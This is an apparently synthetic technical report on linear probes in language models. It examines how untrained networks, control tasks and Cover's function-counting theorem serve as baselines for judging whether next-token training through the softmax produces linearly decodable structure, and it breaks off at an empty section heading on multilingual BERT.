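# Untrained networks and control tasks as baselines for explaining linear structure in language models

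## Linear probes, the softmax output layer, and what an untrained network can test

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Inside the network each word becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and linear probing is a standard way to find out what information those vectors carry. A researcher runs the trained network over sentences with known labels, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, records the vectors, and fits a linear classifier (a weighted sum with a threshold) to predict the label from the vector. Probes score well for a wide range of properties, from grammar to the truth of a statement, and many researchers conclude that language models learn to store concepts as directions in space. But a probe can also score well on an untrained network, whose weights are random numbers. The untrained network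 is therefore a useful baseline and a way to test theories about where the linear structure comes from.

### From a sentence to a probability

Given the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet", a competent language model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is" as the next word, although the nearest noun is singular. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which first split text into tokens (words or fragments of words). Suppose that each word here is one token. The model looks up a vector for each of the five tokens in a table called the embedding matrix. At this point, the vector for "cabinet" does not depend on the earlier word "keys".

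The vectors then go through a stack of, say, 24 layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and a feed-forward step transforms each position's vector separately. Each step adds its output to the existing vector. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) write this as r(l+1) = r(l) + Δ(l), where r(l) is the vector entering layer l and Δ(l) is what the layer adds. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one position and layer is called a hidden state. After layer 12, the hidden state at "cabinet" is the embedding of "cabinet" plus the output of twelve layers, and in a trained model part of that output comes from "keys".

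After the last layer comes the readout, also known as the unembedding matrix, which has one vector w for every item in the vocabulary. The score of an item, its logit, is the dot product h·w of its vector with the last hidden state h. (Most models rescale the hidden state just before this step; h here means the rescaled vector.) A softmax turns the logits into probabilities: it exponentiates each one and divides by the sum Z of all the exponentials. With x for the text so far,

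p(are | x) = exp(h·w_are) / Z

and the same Z stands under the probability of "is". Dividing one probability by the other cancels Z, and taking the logarithm leaves

log [ p(are | x) / p(is | x) ] = h·(w_are − w_is).

The left side, the log-odds of the two words, is linear in the last hidden state, and the vector w_are − w_is is the same for every sentence. A log-odds of 2 always means that "are" is about 7.4 times as probable as "is". So every model with this output layer contains a linear classifier for each pair of vocabulary items, whatever its weights are. Training adjusts all the weights together, from the embeddings to the readout, by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next.

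### Fitting and scoring a probe

A linear probe has the same form as the readout, but researchers fit it separately, on a frozen network. They choose a layer and a position, collect hidden states together with labels for some property, and train the probe to predict the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, predict a word's part of speech from its hidden state h as softmax(Ah + b), where the matrix A has one row for each tag and b is an offset. Only A and b change during fitting. For a label with two values, the probe reduces to one weight vector and a threshold. Researchers often fit a probe at every layer. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) does this with the hidden state at the last token of a question to find the depth at which a transformer has computed the answer.

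*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) takes the labels for its singular-or-plural probe from existing grammatical tags on the verbs in a corpus of about 1.58 million sentences.

From here on, linear decodability means a probe's score on held-out examples, which were not used to fit it. *Inside the Loop* (2026), a study of small transformers that trace a path through a permutation, fits its probes on 4,000 of 5,000 fresh prompts. It splits by prompt, so no permutation appears on both sides of the split. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fits probes to models from the Pythia family, whose developers released checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at many points in training). In nearly all of its probes, it keeps prompts that share a noun, a pair of names or a pair of numbers on the same side of the split. Otherwise a probe could learn from one sentence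 that "keys" goes with "plural" and use that to answer correctly on another.

A probe's score also depends on exactly how the property is defined. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe a GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that distinguished black stones from white scored only 62 to 75 percent, while probes that distinguished "my stone" from "your stone" reached 99 percent at the fourth of seven layers. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is meaningful only for a named model, layer, property and dataset. They also distinguish between forming a representation and using it. A probe tests only the first, because the network may not use a property that can be read from its hidden state.

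### The claim under test

The output layer may explain why so many properties are linearly decodable. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) proves, for a simplified model of next-token prediction, that the softmax with cross-entropy loss and the implicit bias of gradient descent together favour linear representations of concepts. Roughly, the readout compares contexts only through dot products, so training tends to represent the same difference in meaning as the same difference between vectors. The claim under test is that next-token training through the softmax also makes concepts linear in the intermediate layers, which goes further than this proof.

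The proof covers only the final hidden state, since no other hidden state appears in its formula for the next-token probability. Lee and colleagues object that people who cite it for earlier layers are going beyond what anyone has established. But linear structure is strongest in those earlier layers. In the studies the survey collects, probes and interventions for sentiment work best in the middle of the network and weaken towards the end, and in one 28-layer model the best layer for a set of traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy is the fifteenth. The survey lists this mismatch among the field's open problems.

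The softmax argument has some force at earlier layers. The residual stream is a sum, so whatever layer 12 writes is still in the total when the readout multiplies it, unless a later layer cancels it. But the layers in between are nonlinear, and the softmax does not require a concept to be linear at layer 12 as long as it is linear by layer 24. Saurez and colleagues instead attribute linearity to the architecture. Attention and the readout both act on the residual stream through linear maps, so on their account any feature that passes through them has to sit in a fixed subspace. Jiang and colleagues, however, write that linear structure does not depend on the choice of architecture. An untrained network is relevant to this dispute because it has the same architecture but has not been trained.

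### Linear decodability is not a linear direction

So far, this report has used "linear" in two senses, which Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) separate in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. A concept is linear in the first sense if a linear probe can measure it, and in the second if the difference vectors of word pairs that differ only in that concept, such as king minus queen and man minus woman, all point the same way. The two made-up arrangements of four words below show the difference in two dimensions.

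| Word | Arrangement A | Arrangement B |
|---|---|---|
| man | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| woman | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| king | (−1, 3) | (−1, 3) |
| queen | (1, 5) | (1, 1) |

In both arrangements the male words have a negative first coordinate and the female words a positive one, so a probe with weights (1, 0) and threshold zero classifies all four correctly. In arrangement A, man minus woman and king minus queen are both (−2, −2), so gender has a linear direction, a single vector along which the concept changes in the same way for every pair. In arrangement B, king minus queen is (−2, 2), at a right angle to man minus woman, and adding the step from man to woman to "king" gives (1, 5), far from "queen".

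In their theory, Jiang and colleagues define a concept as linearly encoded when its difference vectors all lie along one unit vector. Even a high probe score is evidence for a weaker property than the one they derive.

Even where a linear direction exists, a probe's weights need not point along it. In arrangement A, the probe is (1, 0) and the step from male to female is (2, 2), 45 degrees apart. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that this happens because a difference vector and a probe's weights respond differently to a change of coordinates. If the second coordinate is stretched tenfold, the step becomes (2, 20), but the probe (1, 0) still classifies exactly as before. The training loss does not determine the coordinates either, because, as Park and colleagues point out, transforming the hidden states by an invertible matrix and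 applying the matching inverse to the readout leaves every probability unchanged.

Having a linear direction is normally a stronger condition than being readable by a linear probe, but a probe can fail to read a concept that has its own direction when a network packs many concepts into few dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) considers hidden states that are sums of fixed vectors, one per feature, with at most k features present at a time. A nonlinear decoder can recover the features if the number of dimensions grows in proportion to k (times a logarithm). Linear probes need it to grow almost as k squared, because the other features interfere with the reading.

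### Four contributions to one score

Suppose a probe on layer 12 correctly identifies whether the subject is singular or plural in 95 percent of held-out sentences. Four factors contribute to that accuracy.

Some of a probe's accuracy comes from the input. In most English sentences the noun just before the verb is the subject, so a classifier that saw only the word before the verb would comfortably beat chance. The architecture also contributes, because even a transformer with random weights carries each embedding along in the residual stream and mixes earlier positions into later ones. The rest comes from what the network learned in training, which is the part the claim is about.

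The remaining contribution to a probe's score comes from training the probe, and it is the easiest to forget. A probe for a two-way label on hidden states with 1,024 entries has 1,025 adjustable numbers, so it can fit almost any labelling of 1,025 or fewer sentences. Scoring on held-out data reveals this overfitting. However, it does not reveal that a probe has learned the label for each word and uses the hidden state only to identify the word, unless the training and test sets share no words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post that accompanied Hewitt and Liang's paper, compares this to a camera, which nobody credits with image classification just because a neural network can label its photographs. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists regularization, the optimizer, early stopping, the handling of unequal classes and the split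 itself among the choices that also affect a probe's score.

These contributions to probe accuracy do not simply add up. If a probe can reach 93 percent from the input alone, training the network can raise accuracy by only a few points, however much the network learned. An accuracy of 95 percent also doesn't show how much each source contributed. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), which probes language models for geometric constraints in design sketches, accordingly does not treat high probe accuracy as proof that pretraining produced the representation.

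The untrained baseline is the score of the same probe, on the same data, applied to a network with the same architecture but randomly initialized weights (the step-0 checkpoint). Because the input, the architecture and the way the probe is trained are the same, the gap between the trained and untrained scores isolates what training the network added.

The control task gives each distinct word (word type) the same random label at every occurrence, so a probe can solve it only by memorizing word identity. This isolates how much the probe's own training contributes to its score. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

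Hewitt and Liang present control tasks as a complement to random baselines. The two address different concerns, since a probe could score far better on the trained network than on the untrained one and still owe much of its success to memorizing words. *Decodable but Not Actionable* addresses several concerns by shuffling the labels, randomizing the weights, and running a classifier directly on the raw input.

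Neither check isolates the effect of the softmax. The gap in probe scores between a trained and an untrained network reflects everything that happened during training, including the text, the optimizer, the objective and the output layer through which the objective acted. A large gap would be consistent with the account of Jiang and colleagues, but also with the possibility that the linear structure comes from the statistics of the text and would arise under any reasonable objective. A small gap is more of a problem for their claim, to the extent that the claim rests on probe scores, because next-token training cannot explain a score that the network already had before training.

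## Why random weights leave so much for a linear probe to read

An untrained transformer has learned nothing about English, but its hidden states still depend on the input, and simply enough that a linear classifier can recover a good deal about the sentence. Some geometry and a counting theorem from 1965 explain how much it can recover.

### Random embeddings and random attention

Suppose a model has hidden states with d = 1,024 entries. Before training, its embedding matrix consists of independent random draws, usually from a normal distribution with mean zero. Each vocabulary item therefore has a vector pointing in a random direction, and two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. Their cosine has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, about 0.03 here. Even among the 1.25 billion pairs in a vocabulary of 50,000 items, the most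 similar pair has a cosine of only about 0.2. The directions are unrelated to meaning, so "keys" is on average no closer to "key" than to "cabinet".

Because the vectors are nearly perpendicular, a linear probe can detect which ones are in a sum. The dot product of the vector for "keys" with a sum of ten word vectors of length one is close to 1 if "keys" is among the ten and close to 0 if it is not, with a typical error of about 0.1 from the other words. A linear probe computes this kind of dot product. The error grows with the square root of the number of words, reaching about 0.3 for a hundred words and becoming as large as the signal for a thousand.

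Attention in an untrained network produces sums of this kind. At each position it computes a score for that position and every earlier one, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) calculated the variance of these scores in a randomly initialized GPT-style model. It is d²σ⁴/H for a model with width d, H attention heads, and weight matrices whose entries have standard deviation σ. With their settings (d = 768, H = 12, σ = 0.02), the variance is about 0.0079, which is a standard deviation of about 0.09. Scores that differ by 0.09 give weights that differ by about 9 percent, so at position m every token so far gets a weight close to 1/m.

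A random attention step comes close to a plain average of the tokens up to that point. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, tested this by replacing attention with that average and tracking how similar the tokens of a sequence became over twelve layers. The similarity curves for random attention and the average nearly coincided for sequences of 16 and 512 tokens.

Attention also multiplies the vectors by random matrices, but unrelated vectors stay nearly perpendicular afterward. The model then adds the result to the residual stream. After one attention step, the state at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet" is the embedding of "cabinet" plus the average of all five words' embeddings, transformed by the random matrices. The first part identifies the current word. The second is an approximate bag of words, which reflects which words occurred and how often, but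 not their order.

### Initialization scale, depth and normalization

The balance between the embedding and the attention output depends on the scale of the initial weights. In the analysis by Chi and colleagues, each entry of the embedding has variance σ², and each entry of the attention output at position m has variance d²σ⁴/m. The ratio is d²σ²/m, or 236/m with their settings, so at the twentieth token the attention output, which averages the context, has about twelve times the variance of the word's own embedding. The current word is still easy to read, because the state's cosine with that word's embedding is about 0.28, compared with a typical 0.04 for an unrelated vocabulary item.

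With σ = 0.002 the ratio falls to 2.4/m, and the word's own embedding dominates from the third token on. With σ = 0.2 the scores have a variance of about 79, so the softmax gives most of the weight to a few arbitrary tokens in the context. Chi and colleagues simulated all three scales and found that their formula fitted best at the smallest, but the variance of the output fell with position even at 0.2.

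Each layer adds another random mixture to the state, so the current word's share of it shrinks with depth. GPT-style initialization partly counteracts this by giving some weights smaller initial values in deeper models. For example, *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) divides the initial scale of the feed-forward weights by √(2n) in a model with n layers.

The feed-forward steps instead push all states towards one shared direction. Li and colleagues fed 2,000 sequences of random vectors through untrained twelve-layer networks and compared the final states at the last token. With attention alone, the average cosine between states from different sequences was 0.0001, indistinguishable from zero. With feed-forward steps alone it was 0.25, and with both it was 0.46.

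The nonlinear function in the feed-forward step makes the representations of different inputs more similar. A ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so its outputs have a positive average whatever the input, and the next matrix maps this common part to the same direction every time. Li and colleagues prove that two independent random inputs have an expected cosine of 1/π, about 0.32, after one simplified ReLU layer, and that this cosine climbs towards 1 as layers accumulate. With tanh, which treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically, the expected cosine stays at zero. Attention makes representations even more similar, because averaging cancels what differs between tokens and keeps what they share. In the simplified setting, which has no residual stream, a single averaging step over 128 tokens raised the cosine from 0.31 to 0.98.

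This contraction ruins the untrained network's own predictions. In one of the tests by Li and colleagues, the token the network predicted most often came up 58.5 times as often as the top token under uniform random choice. In principle, though, the contraction does little harm to a linear probe, because a vector common to all states adds the same constant to every score, and the probe's offset absorbs it. A cosine of 0.46 leaves roughly 54 percent of the squared length to vary with the input. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (2024) reports a similar result within single sequences. In three sampled sequences, the token states of randomly initialized transformers keep full rank at every layer, although one direction is much larger than the rest. A probe fitted to uncentred states by gradient descent may still converge slowly, which can make an untrained baseline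 too low.

A probe can also read a token's position. Many models add a random vector for each position to the token embedding, and a probe can recognize these vectors just as it recognizes words. Chi and colleagues tested a frozen, untrained transformer without position vectors. They fed it random vectors and trained a small classifier to predict each token's place in a sequence of 512. The classifier's average error was lower than the 128 places that result from always guessing the middle, and it was lower still on networks with more layers.

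The classifier succeeded because the attention output is an average of m vectors, and the spread of an average shrinks as m grows. The mean of the attention output is zero at every position, so a linear probe could not read position directly from it. Chi and colleagues instead used a two-layer classifier with a ReLU between the layers. Random feed-forward steps inside the network can help turn the spread into a signal that a linear probe can read, since the average output of a ReLU is proportional to the spread of its input.

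### Cover's theorem

The geometry shows what a probe could read, which is separate from how many different labellings a probe can fit, whether or not the labels relate to the input.

Thomas Cover answered this in 1965. Take N points in d dimensions and give each one of two labels, which can be done in 2^N ways. A labelling is linearly separable if some hyperplane through the origin has all the points with one label on one side and all the rest on the other. If the points are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent, the number of separable labellings is

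C(N, d) = 2 · Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} (N−1 choose k).

The count doesn't depend on where the points lie. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines the proof, which adds the points one at a time. Every separable labelling of N points extends to a new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when a separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, since a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point removes one dimension, so C(N, d−1) labellings extend in both ways. This gives C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and the formula follows.

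A probe's offset counts as one extra dimension, as *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) notes. For four points in a plane and a probe with an offset, d is 3, so the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 linearly separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two labellings are those in which diagonally opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners have different labels.

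For larger numbers, the formula is easier to read as a coin-tossing problem. The fraction of separable labellings, C(N, d)/2^N, is the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 fair tosses. With no offset and d = 1,024, this is the probability of at most 1,023 heads in N − 1 tosses.

- With N = 1,500 points, 1,499 tosses give about 750 heads, with a standard deviation of 19. The limit of 1,023 is 14 standard deviations above the average, so all but a fraction smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ of the labellings are separable.
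- With N = 2,048, exactly half are.
- With N = 3,000, the expected number of heads is about 1,500 and the limit lies 17 standard deviations below it. Fewer than one labelling in 10⁶⁰ is separable.

The change from almost all to almost none is abrupt, and *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) notes that in high dimension it approaches a step where the number of points is twice the dimension. A researcher therefore learns nothing about the network when a probe perfectly classifies a training set of 1,500 hidden states of this size, because a perfect fit exists for practically any labels.

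Real hidden states are not in general position. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends the theorem to such cases. If the points span only r dimensions, the number of separable labellings is at most C(N, r), however many coordinates the vectors have.

Repeated words are the most relevant case for language. At the embedding layer, without position vectors, every occurrence of "the" is the same point, so no classifier can give two occurrences different labels. A set of 1,500 tokens drawn from 400 word types has only 400 distinct points there, so of its 2^1500 labellings the probe can fit only the 2^400 that give every occurrence of a word type the same label. From the first attention layer on, occurrences of "the" in different contexts have different vectors, so a probe can fit more labellings even though the network has learned nothing.

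The theorem gives the number of labellings that a hyperplane can separate. It does not guarantee that training will find such a hyperplane or that the hyperplane will leave any margin between the classes.

### Fitting the training set and predicting new examples

Cover's paper also deals with held-out accuracy. Suppose a probe has fitted N labelled points. Under Cover's definition, as restated by Häberle and Bölcskei, a new point is ambiguous if one hyperplane that fits the old labels puts it in the first class and another puts it in the second. In general position, the proportion of separable labellings that leave the new point ambiguous is C(N, d−1)/C(N, d), the same ratio as in the proof above. For d = 1,024 and N = 1,500 it is practically 1, so the training labels don't settle the class of practically any new point, and the probe's answer depends on which fitting hyperplane the optimizer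 reaches. Even at N = 3,000, in the rare cases where the labels are separable at all, about half of new points remain ambiguous.

In *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023) fitted linear probes for the sentiment of tweets to the final hidden states of GPT-2, using 300 tweets for training and 59 for testing. With random weights, the probe reached 85.7 percent accuracy on the training tweets and 57.8 percent on the test tweets. With the pretrained weights, it reached 95.3 and 86.3 percent. Even the smallest GPT-2 has 768 entries per state, more than the number of training tweets, so the probe on random states probably stopped well short of the best available fit. Each test tweet changes the test score by 1.7 points, but the random-weight probe's 28-point gap between training and test accuracy is hard to explain except as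 overfitting.

Whether a probe can predict random labels on held-out examples depends on how the labels relate to the words. If a researcher tosses a coin for every example, the label of a held-out example is independent of the training data, so expected accuracy is 50 percent however well the probe fits its training set. The labels of a control task are also meaningless, but the probe can predict them because each word always has the same label and the same words appear in the test sentences.

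Even a crude probe can read random labels from random embeddings. Suppose each of 1,000 word types has a random embedding of length one in 1,024 dimensions and a random label of +1 or −1. Multiplying each embedding by its label and adding the results gives the probe's weight vector. The score for "cabinet" is its own label plus 999 small terms from its dot products with the other embeddings. Each term has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so together they add noise with a standard deviation of about 1, and the score has the right sign about 84 percent of the time. A fitted probe does better because 1,000 random vectors in 1,024 dimensions are linearly independent, so some weight vector classifies every type correctly. With many thousands of types, a probe can no longer fit them all, but common words make up most of any text, and a probe that gets those right will still score well.

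### Random features

So far the untrained network has only supplied word identities for the probe to look up. Its nonlinear steps let the probe do more.

A classifier that adds up a score for each word cannot sort the reviews "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad" into positive and negative. The word "not" would have to lower the score of "good" and raise the score of "bad", but it adds the same amount to both. This is the square from the previous example, with the positive reviews at diagonally opposite corners. One extra feature solves the problem. Let b be 1 if the review contains "bad" and 0 otherwise, let n be the same for "not", and let r = max(0, b + n − 1), which is 1 only for "not bad". Then the score 1 − 2b − 2n + 4r is +1 for both positive reviews and −1 for both negative ones. The classifier is still linear in b, n and r, but r is a nonlinear function of the words.

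A random feed-forward layer contains thousands of units, each of which bends at a different random combination of its inputs. None of them will be exactly r, but a linear layer on top can weight them to approximate r and many similar functions. In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht passed the input through a fixed set of random nonlinear functions and trained only a linear model on the outputs. With enough random functions, the result approximates a kernel machine, a kind of classifier that compares inputs through a nonlinear measure of similarity. In 2016, Amit Daniely, Roy Frostig and Yoram Singer showed that a deep network's architecture determines such a similarity measure, and that the last hidden layer of a wide enough network approximates it at random initialization. A linear probe on an untrained transformer is also a linear model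 trained on fixed random features.

Normalization affects how useful these features are. Many transformers use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is almost a straight line near zero. Li and colleagues found that the inputs to the GELU units had a standard deviation of about 0.55 when the network normalized its states first, but about 0.011 when it did not. The curved part of GELU contributes a large share of the output at 0.55 but less than 1 percent at 0.011, so the layer is nearly linear without normalization. An untrained network of that kind would therefore give a probe little beyond the bag of words.

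In one test, Zhong and Andreas froze a random two-layer transformer of width 1,024 and trained only its output matrix, separately on each of four tasks. On addition modulo 199, the readout fitted 47.9 percent of the training pairs but got only 0.4 percent of the test pairs right, about what guessing among 199 answers would give. On ten-digit addition, it reached 27.3 percent accuracy. In another task, the input listed markers, each followed by a value, and then repeated one marker. The model had to return that marker's value. The readout reached 17.7 percent accuracy, as one would expect from states that contain the values but hardly reflect which marker each one followed.

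The exception was deciding whether a string of parentheses balances, where the readout scored 92.3 percent. A balanced string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so the counts rule out many unbalanced strings, and an averaging network tends to retain counts. The median fully trained transformer of the same width also scored 92.3 percent in these experiments, so a model may be able to reach that score without using the full rule.

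When Zhong and Andreas trained the input embeddings as well, the random transformers solved all four tasks perfectly. That result shows what random layers can compute when the input encoding is learned. Probing leaves the random encoding fixed, so a probe's score is closer to the output-only test.

### What should be readable before training

These mechanisms lead to definite expectations for a linear probe on an untrained transformer.

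| Property | What the untrained state offers | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech or number of the current word | The word's own random embedding | High for words in the probe's training set, near chance for new ones |
| Position, or sentence length at the last token | Position vectors, or the shrinking spread of the averages | High with position vectors, otherwise improving over the layers |
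| Whether a given word occurred earlier | The average of the tokens so far | High in short sentences, lower as they grow |
| Order of the words | Unequal weights from repeated averaging | Chance after one layer, then weakly above it |
| Which noun governs the verb, with word cues balanced | Random nonlinear combinations only | Near chance |

The comparison between familiar and new words in the first row is the sharpest test of this account. A random embedding contains no information about a word's grammar, so a probe that has learned the part of speech of 5,000 words can classify a new word only from its neighbours, such as a "the" just before it. In a trained network, similar words have similar vectors, so the probe should do much better on new words.

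If attention were a perfectly even average, two sentences with the same words in a different order, ending in the same word, would have identical states at that last word after one layer. Adding position vectors wouldn't change this, because the sum of all the word and position vectors is the same in either order. The actual attention weights vary by about 9 percent, so the state may retain a faint trace of word order.

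A second attention layer passes on more information. It averages states that are already running averages, and earlier words are included in more of them. In a six-word sentence, the second word has a weight of about 0.24 in the average of these averages and the fifth word about 0.06. A probe can therefore learn to tell which of two familiar words came first.

This matters for subject-verb agreement, because in English the subject is usually the first noun. "The keys near the cabinet certainly" and "The cabinet near the keys certainly" contain the same words, but the first needs "are" and the second needs "is". A probe on the second layer of an untrained network could get both right by favouring the number of the earlier noun. A stricter test adds "Near the keys the cabinet certainly" and "Near the cabinet the keys certainly", where the later noun is the subject. Under even averaging, a linear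 probe on the second layer cannot solve all four, because the earlier noun always has the larger weight and the probe would have to favour that noun's number in the first pair and oppose it in the second.

The barrier is not absolute, because deeper layers provide more patterns of weights and more random nonlinear features. With enough training sentences built from a small set of nouns, a probe on a deep untrained network might score somewhat above 50 percent. A researcher who wants the untrained baseline to be low for the right reason should therefore balance word order as well as the words themselves, and test on nouns the probe has not seen.

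## What probes have found in untrained networks

If a probe on an untrained network mostly detects which words are present, it should score well when it saw the test words in training and the label depends on the word, and poorly when the label depends on something else. Researchers have compared trained and untrained versions of recurrent networks, transformers, a model that plays Othello and a model that designs molecules. The trained network's lead ranges from almost nothing to 28 points. Much of this variation can be explained by what the probe had to predict and how many examples it saw, but it also depends on what the researchers meant by "untrained".

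### What counts as untrained

The simplest baseline is the step-0 checkpoint, which the Pythia models include. Without one, a researcher has to draw new random weights and decide how large they should be and whether to replace the embedding matrix too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used several versions of the same Pythia models. One was the step-0 checkpoint. In another, they redrew every weight matrix at random with the mean and variance of its trained counterpart. A third did the same but kept the trained embedding matrix and readout. As a control, they kept the trained network but gave it a fresh random vector for every token, so that two occurrences of "the" received unrelated vectors.

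A cruder baseline skips the network and gives the probe random vectors instead of hidden states.

| Baseline | What a probe can still use | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Step-0 checkpoint | A fixed random vector for each word, and random mixing of the context | Everything learned |
| New random weights at the trained scale | The same, with the sizes that training gave to each matrix | Everything learned except those sizes |
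| Random layers over trained embeddings | Learned similarities between words, and random mixing of the context | What the layers learned to do with context |
| Trained network with random noise as input | Nothing about the words, although the weights are trained | The text |
| Random vectors in place of hidden states | How common each label is | The text, the architecture and the training |

An untrained baseline can randomize the whole network or keep the trained word embeddings, and this choice affects how to interpret a trained model's lead over it. With trained embeddings, a word the probe has not seen lies close to familiar words of the same kind, so the probe will probably label it correctly even if the layers above have learned nothing. If a model beats only a fully random network, its whole lead may therefore come from its embeddings. Hewitt and Liang's Proj0 avoids this problem by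 placing an untrained recurrent layer on top of the trained word representations of the language model ELMo.

The weakest baseline replaces each hidden state with an independent random vector. On held-out examples, a probe trained on these vectors can do no better than always guessing the most common label, so almost any network that passes on its input will beat it. The baseline is much stronger if the researcher draws one random vector per word and reuses it, which amounts to a random embedding table.

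Probe scores also vary with the random seed used to initialize the untrained network. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, probed two untrained recurrent networks with different seeds. With all the probe data, the networks' best part-of-speech scores differed by 0.1 points. With 1 percent of the data, their scores on a harder tagging task were 60.9 and 62.0. One seed is probably enough to establish a gap of ten points, but a gap of half a point needs several. Refitting the probe on other train-test splits does not measure this variation, because the network stays the same.

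The scale of the initial weights can matter more than the seed. Zhang and Bowman drew their weights uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1 and set all biases to zero. Heap and colleagues found that networks with weights redrawn at the trained scale resembled the trained network more than the step-0 checkpoint did, which they suspect is due to the size of the weights.

### Sentence encoders and recurrent networks

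The early results come from recurrent networks, most commonly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a sentence one word at a time and update a running state. In the late 2010s several groups trained such networks to turn a sentence into a single vector and judged the vector by how well a simple classifier could use it. One of the best-known encoders was InferSent, which Alexis Conneau and colleagues introduced in 2017. They trained it on pairs of sentences labeled for whether one follows from the other, and it did much better than encoders trained without labels.

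The following year Conneau and other colleagues probed sentence vectors for particular properties and used untrained LSTMs as a baseline. Zhang and Bowman recount that the untrained networks beat many of the trained ones on several tasks, including predicting which words the sentence contained.

In *No Training Required* (2019), John Wieting and Douwe Kiela combined pretrained word vectors into sentence vectors using networks with random, untrained weights, and trained only a classifier on top. Trained sentence encoders gained surprisingly little over these random ones. The result shows that good word vectors, combined almost arbitrarily, supply most of what the usual classification tasks need. It does not show that a wholly untrained network represents sentences well, because the word vectors were pretrained. This fits the word-identity explanation, though here similar words also had similar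 vectors.

Zhang and Bowman ran a more controlled comparison, varying the training objective while keeping the LSTM architecture and the source of the text as constant as they could. One network translated English into German, a second predicted the next word, a third predicted the neighbouring sentences (skip-thought), and a fourth, an autoencoder, reproduced its input. The training sets ranged from 1 million to 63 million sentences, although translation had at most 5 million. The best language models were bidirectional, with one network reading the sentence forwards and another backwards, and the probe received both states.

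Zhang and Bowman probed for 45 part-of-speech tags and 1,327 supertags from combinatory categorial grammar on text from the *Wall Street Journal*. There are more supertags because each one also specifies how the word combines with its neighbours. For example, a verb that takes an object gets a different supertag from one that does not. The probes had one hidden layer of 1,000 units, so they could fit more than a linear probe can. For comparison, Zhang and Bowman also built a lookup table that gives each word the tag it had most often in the training data.

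With all the probe data, the lookup table scored 89.9 percent on parts of speech and 71.6 percent on supertags. The untrained LSTM scored 93.8 and 85.4 percent, and the best language model scored 97.0 and 93.1 percent. On supertags, the language model beat the lookup table by 21.5 points, and the untrained LSTM beat it by 13.8 points, nearly two thirds as much.

A probe on the random embeddings below the LSTM layers scored 90.2 and 71.6 percent, almost the same as the lookup table. Each word had its own random vector, so the probe could identify the word and learn its usual grammatical tag. Trained embeddings did little better, scoring at most 90.6 percent on parts of speech.

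When Zhang and Bowman trained the probe on only 1 percent of the sentences, the untrained network's best part-of-speech score fell to 79.5 percent, below the lookup table's 81.8, while the best language model still reached 94.8. On supertags, the untrained network scored 62.0 percent and the language model 83.9. Even the embeddings' scores now differed, at 79.5 percent for the random ones and 89.7 for those of the best language models. This is what one would expect if the untrained network's activations only identify words, because a probe trained on fewer sentences has seen fewer words and has to label more new ones.

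Zhang and Bowman tested the explanation directly. They trained a classifier to predict, from the hidden state at one word, the word a fixed number of places away, choosing among roughly 1,000 moderately common words. The classifier did worse with every trained network than with the untrained one. Training had made the states less useful for recovering neighbouring words and more useful for recovering grammar, so information about neighbouring words cannot explain the trained networks' scores. It can explain the untrained network's scores, because a probe can memorize which tags go with which combinations of neighbouring words.

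The architecture also accounts for some of the untrained network's score. The network read the sentence in both directions and scored 85.4 percent on supertags, slightly above the 84.9 percent of the best language model that read only forwards. On this task, access to the words on the right helped the probe as much as training on tens of millions of sentences without that access. When the probe was trained on 1 percent of its data, the forward model led by 14 points.

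The autoencoders are relevant to the claim about the softmax because, like the language models, they learned by assigning probabilities to words. They learned to copy their input almost perfectly, but with the full probe data their best scores were 93.1 and 84.5 percent, slightly below the untrained network's. Training a network to predict words is therefore not enough to make grammar easier to read, at least for a probe with one hidden layer. The effect depends on which words the network has to predict and from what input.

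### Word pieces and multilingual BERT

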